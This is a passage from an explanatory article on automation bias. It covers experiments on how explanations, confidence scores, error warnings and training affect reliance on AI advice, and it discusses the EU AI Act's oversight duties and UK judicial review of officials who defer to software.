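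These people were a minority, and because every recommendation came with a score, the experiment can't show how much the scores helped. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, one of the ordinary designs displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and people who saw it did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes a meta-analysis of more than 300 results in which neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. An average can hide designs that help and others that harm, but this one shows that adding either feature doesn't guarantee improvement.

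The effect depends largely on whether the scores are accurate. Well-calibrated scores improved decisions in the logic-puzzle experiment. A developer could also hide low-confidence outputs, as the knee-scan study proposed. None of these experiments displayed a range, so they don't show whether an aid official would act differently after seeing "18 to 47" instead of "33".

An error rate for the whole system is easier to provide than a score for each case, but it can't show users which outputs are wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings of this kind in three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for signs of a disease. The AI's mistakes leaned towards either false positives or false negatives. In the first experiment, 116 people were shown the AI's error rate, worded as either "20% wrong" or "80% correct", and 59 were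 told nothing about errors. Everyone classified 60 samples with the AI and then another 25 alone. People can pick up an AI's bias and repeat it when they no longer have the AI, and the warnings reduced this effect.

How well warnings work may depend on the kind of error. When mistakes mostly go in one direction, a person who looks for them can find a pattern. A warning of the same length would be less useful for random mistakes, because it could only encourage general caution.

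### One score or several ratings

Recruitment software often gives each applicant a single overall score. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied how 93 people chose applicants with such a tool. According to Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, participants saw a dashboard with a suitability score, information about the applicant's education, abilities and personality, and a conversation between the applicant and a chatbot. They could open more detailed pages to check the dashboard's assessment.

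Participants made better choices when the tool rated applicants on several factors instead of giving one overall score. Information about the tool's error rate and biases also helped them choose suitable applicants more often. Reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. Accountability also had no significant effect on the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulations.

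Component ratings may work because they make checking easier. A recruiter can't tell from an application whether "78% suitable" is right, but can compare a low rating for language skills with the languages the applicant lists. Kupfer and colleagues found that people who verified the tool's assessment more thoroughly made better decisions. However, the experiment was small, with 93 participants split among several groups. The overall improvement in decisions also doesn't show how much came from rejecting bad recommendations rather than accepting good ones.

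Showing a recruiter several ratings can also mislead. A rating like "Personality: 4 out of 5" looks like a measurement, and the recruiter has no easy way to check it. If the software infers every rating from the same few facts, five good ratings are little more evidence than one.

### The designs compared

| Design | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent written explanation | The public accepted more right and more wrong predictions (Xu and colleagues) | Larger losses when the AI is wrong |
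| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists accepted more right diagnoses and about as many wrong ones (Spitzer and colleagues) | More text to read |
| List of five diagnoses | Radiologists accepted most of the wrong first choices (Spitzer and colleagues) | May discourage other ideas |
| Explanation that is quick to check | Fewer wrong answers accepted on hard mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Needs a task with checkable evidence |
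| Click, wait or answer first | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, no overall gain (Buçinca and colleagues); failed in psychiatry (*AI Watchdog*) | Slower and more complex; some right suggestions lost |
| Confidence score | Some people used cut-offs (Bansal and colleagues); no significant average effect (Big Medium) | Misleading if poorly calibrated |
| Warning about error rate | People picked up less of the AI's bias (Vicente and Matute) | Can't identify which outputs are wrong |
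| Several ratings instead of one score | Better choices of applicants in one small experiment (Kupfer and colleagues) | Each rating may look like a measurement |

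## Teaching users and legal duties to warn them

An organisation that can't redesign its software can still train the people who use it. It can teach them how automation goes wrong in general, warn them that a particular system makes mistakes, or have them practise on cases where the system fails.

In Skitka's follow-up experiment, general lessons reduced commission errors, in which users follow a false instruction, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem the aid fails to report. Someone who remembers the lesson can check an instruction before following it. When the aid reports nothing, the user has no prompt to check and must keep watching the gauges, which probably depends more on attention than on knowledge. Lessons can also make people reject good answers, as the explanatory video about language models as machines did.

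Warnings may work better when they include information about the system's errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference in the simulated cockpit. Stating an error rate helped people who classified tissue samples, and information about error rates and biases helped recruiters choose applicants. These experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

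### Practice with failures

Seeing a system fail can make people too cautious. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) summarises a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues. Participants initially assumed that an automated aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Participants who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. A trainer who explains a failure may therefore undo the caution it produced.

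Feedback worked better in Jones and colleagues' experiment, but those participants only had to learn whether a chatbot was good or bad. Users of a real system have to learn which of its outputs are bad, and they can learn this from practice only if the failures share a feature, such as poor image quality.

Ordinary experience may not include enough failures to learn from. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, the chance that a trainee sees at least one error in 20 practice cases is

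1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

so about one trainee in three would see none. With an error rate of 1%, about four in five would see none. Trainers therefore have to pick failures deliberately, and then tell trainees the real error rate so that they don't think the system is worse than it is.

The clinicians in the knee-scan study had seen examples of the AI's mistakes, but they still sometimes changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The study had no comparison group that didn't see the examples, so it is unclear whether seeing them made these errors less frequent.

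Trainers can also combine methods. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations, then used a web application that included a chatbot. Researchers would have to give some students only the lecture or only the application to find out which part helped.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

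*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether trained professionals resist flawed advice. Its participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources.

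The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians had to list three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one, and propose up to three next steps. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the results:

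| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was twice as large, or about 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their loss on the flawed cases was about 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points.

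As in the mammography experiment, not all of this is harm, because the comparison group had *correct* advice on the same cases.

The trial also can't show whether the training worked, since every participant had taken the course. It shows that 20 hours of instruction, including practice in critical evaluation or at least lessons about it, did not make these physicians immune to flawed advice. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to withhold the course from some physicians at random and give both flawed and error-free advice to each group. Then

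benefit of training = loss from flawed advice without training − loss with training

If untrained physicians also lost 14 points, the course made no difference. If they lost 25, it prevented 11 points of loss. The course could even have increased the loss, because teaching physicians to write prompts may encourage them to consult the model more often. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 physicians, also recruited only people with AI training, so it doesn't measure the effect of training either.

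A later trial suggests that changing the interface helps even after training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice contained errors in three cases for both groups. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both derived from three language models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

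The trial tested the two parts together, so it can't separate their effects. But only the ratings for individual cases could have helped physicians tell the flawed recommendations from the sound ones.

### The EU's rule on automation bias

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes awareness of automation bias a legal matter. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The rule covers "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission has estimated at 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in education, asylum or criminal proceedings. Others are regulated products or safety components of such products.

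The Act divides the work between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it:

| Who | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and enable them to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
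| Both | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Already applies |

Article 14 describes automation bias as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. The high-risk rules were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It also weakened the literacy duty, so organisations no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

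Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using older diagnostic software to which Article 14 has never applied.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

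### Criticisms of the awareness rule

Laux and Ruschemeier object that awareness is only one influence on automation bias. Others include tiredness, workload, task difficulty and how the interface presents information. Kazim and Tomlinson cite research suggesting that people under a heavy mental load may over-rely on a system even if they don't trust it much. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning knew that the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. A provider might nevertheless treat Article 14 as requiring only a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

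The duties also don't match who controls the causes of automation bias. A provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews in a day. Only the article on providers mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with the article on deployers, so that "necessary" training and support for a deployer's staff includes help with automation bias. That reading is plausible, but the law doesn't state it.

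A provider can exempt some systems in listed areas, such as education, from the rule by judging that they pose no significant risk. One possible reason is that a system isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a reviewer with automation bias may accept the output without checking it. The provider must document its judgement and show it to authorities on request, but doesn't need their approval before selling the product.

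Compliance is hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind. A single bad decision is rarely enough to prove that automation bias caused it, and re-creating the decision as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine records, such as time stamps showing how long each review took.

Even then, the right decision may be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a recruitment tool says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), which is below the limit, but interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal, so a reviewer could reasonably consider the process fair. An investigator who sees only the reviewer's approval can't tell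 whether the reviewer considered the disparity or never noticed it.

The rule could also encourage too much caution. It mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion, so a provider might protect itself with an interface that leads people to reject good outputs. Some of the resulting harm would fall on the people affected by those decisions.

### The case for the rule

The Act guards more against wrongly accepting a system's output than against wrongly overruling it. This is defensible if the purpose of oversight is to keep decisions in human hands, because a person who wrongly accepts an output may have left the decision to the software, while one who wrongly overrules it has at least made the decision.

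General wording also suits a field where the evidence is still changing. A law requiring every system to display explanations would have fixed in place a design that often makes people accept more wrong answers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards refer instead to the current state of research, which would require providers to update their methods.

Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider therefore has to find out whether its measures work, and can't just issue a warning. They mention testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require everywhere. A provider could run a modest version before selling a system, by including known errors in a set of test cases and counting how many wrong and right outputs reviewers accept. This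 would measure reviewers' behaviour, which is much easier to prove than their state of mind.

As a separate safeguard, EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the company's score had been decisive in the final decision on a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a person formally made it and the provider and deployer met their duties under the AI Act.

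### How courts could review an official's deference

Courts can also examine what an official did with an output. In the UK, judicial review lets a court decide whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. In 2023, Kazim and Tomlinson identified several principles of judicial review that could apply to automation bias, but found that courts had not yet applied any of them to it.

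Suppose a council uses software to flag benefit claims as "high risk", and an official refuses a flagged claim. If the official relied on the flag and ignored the claimant's bank statements, the council may have failed to take account of a relevant consideration. If the software was designed only to select claims for closer review, treating its flag as evidence of fraud could be an error of fact or reliance on an irrelevant consideration. An official who automatically refuses every flagged claim may have unlawfully "fettered" their discretion by giving up the freedom to decide each case on its merits. The official may also have breached the duty to make adequate inquiries.

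Some claims would not require a court to discuss automation bias. If the refusal letter shows that the official overlooked the bank statements, the claimant can win on that ground, whatever caused the oversight. A claim that officials have become too dependent on the software is much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson think the best evidence would be data on how often officials depart from the software's outputs, but the government may not collect it in enough detail or make it public.

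A high rate of agreement wouldn't be conclusive either, since officials and software may reach the same conclusion independently. A council could get better evidence by hiding the flag on a random sample of claims and comparing the refusal rates, as in the experiment with Spanish physicians.

Courts also can't assume that officials defer to software more than to people. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance, with the prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a person. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the person in any of the studies, and civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc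 attribute the civil servants' response to a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claimants for scrutiny, partly by nationality.

The second study instead found that participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name than a Dutch one. An overall rate of agreement could hide such a pattern, so a court would need to see how often officials followed the software for each group of claimants.
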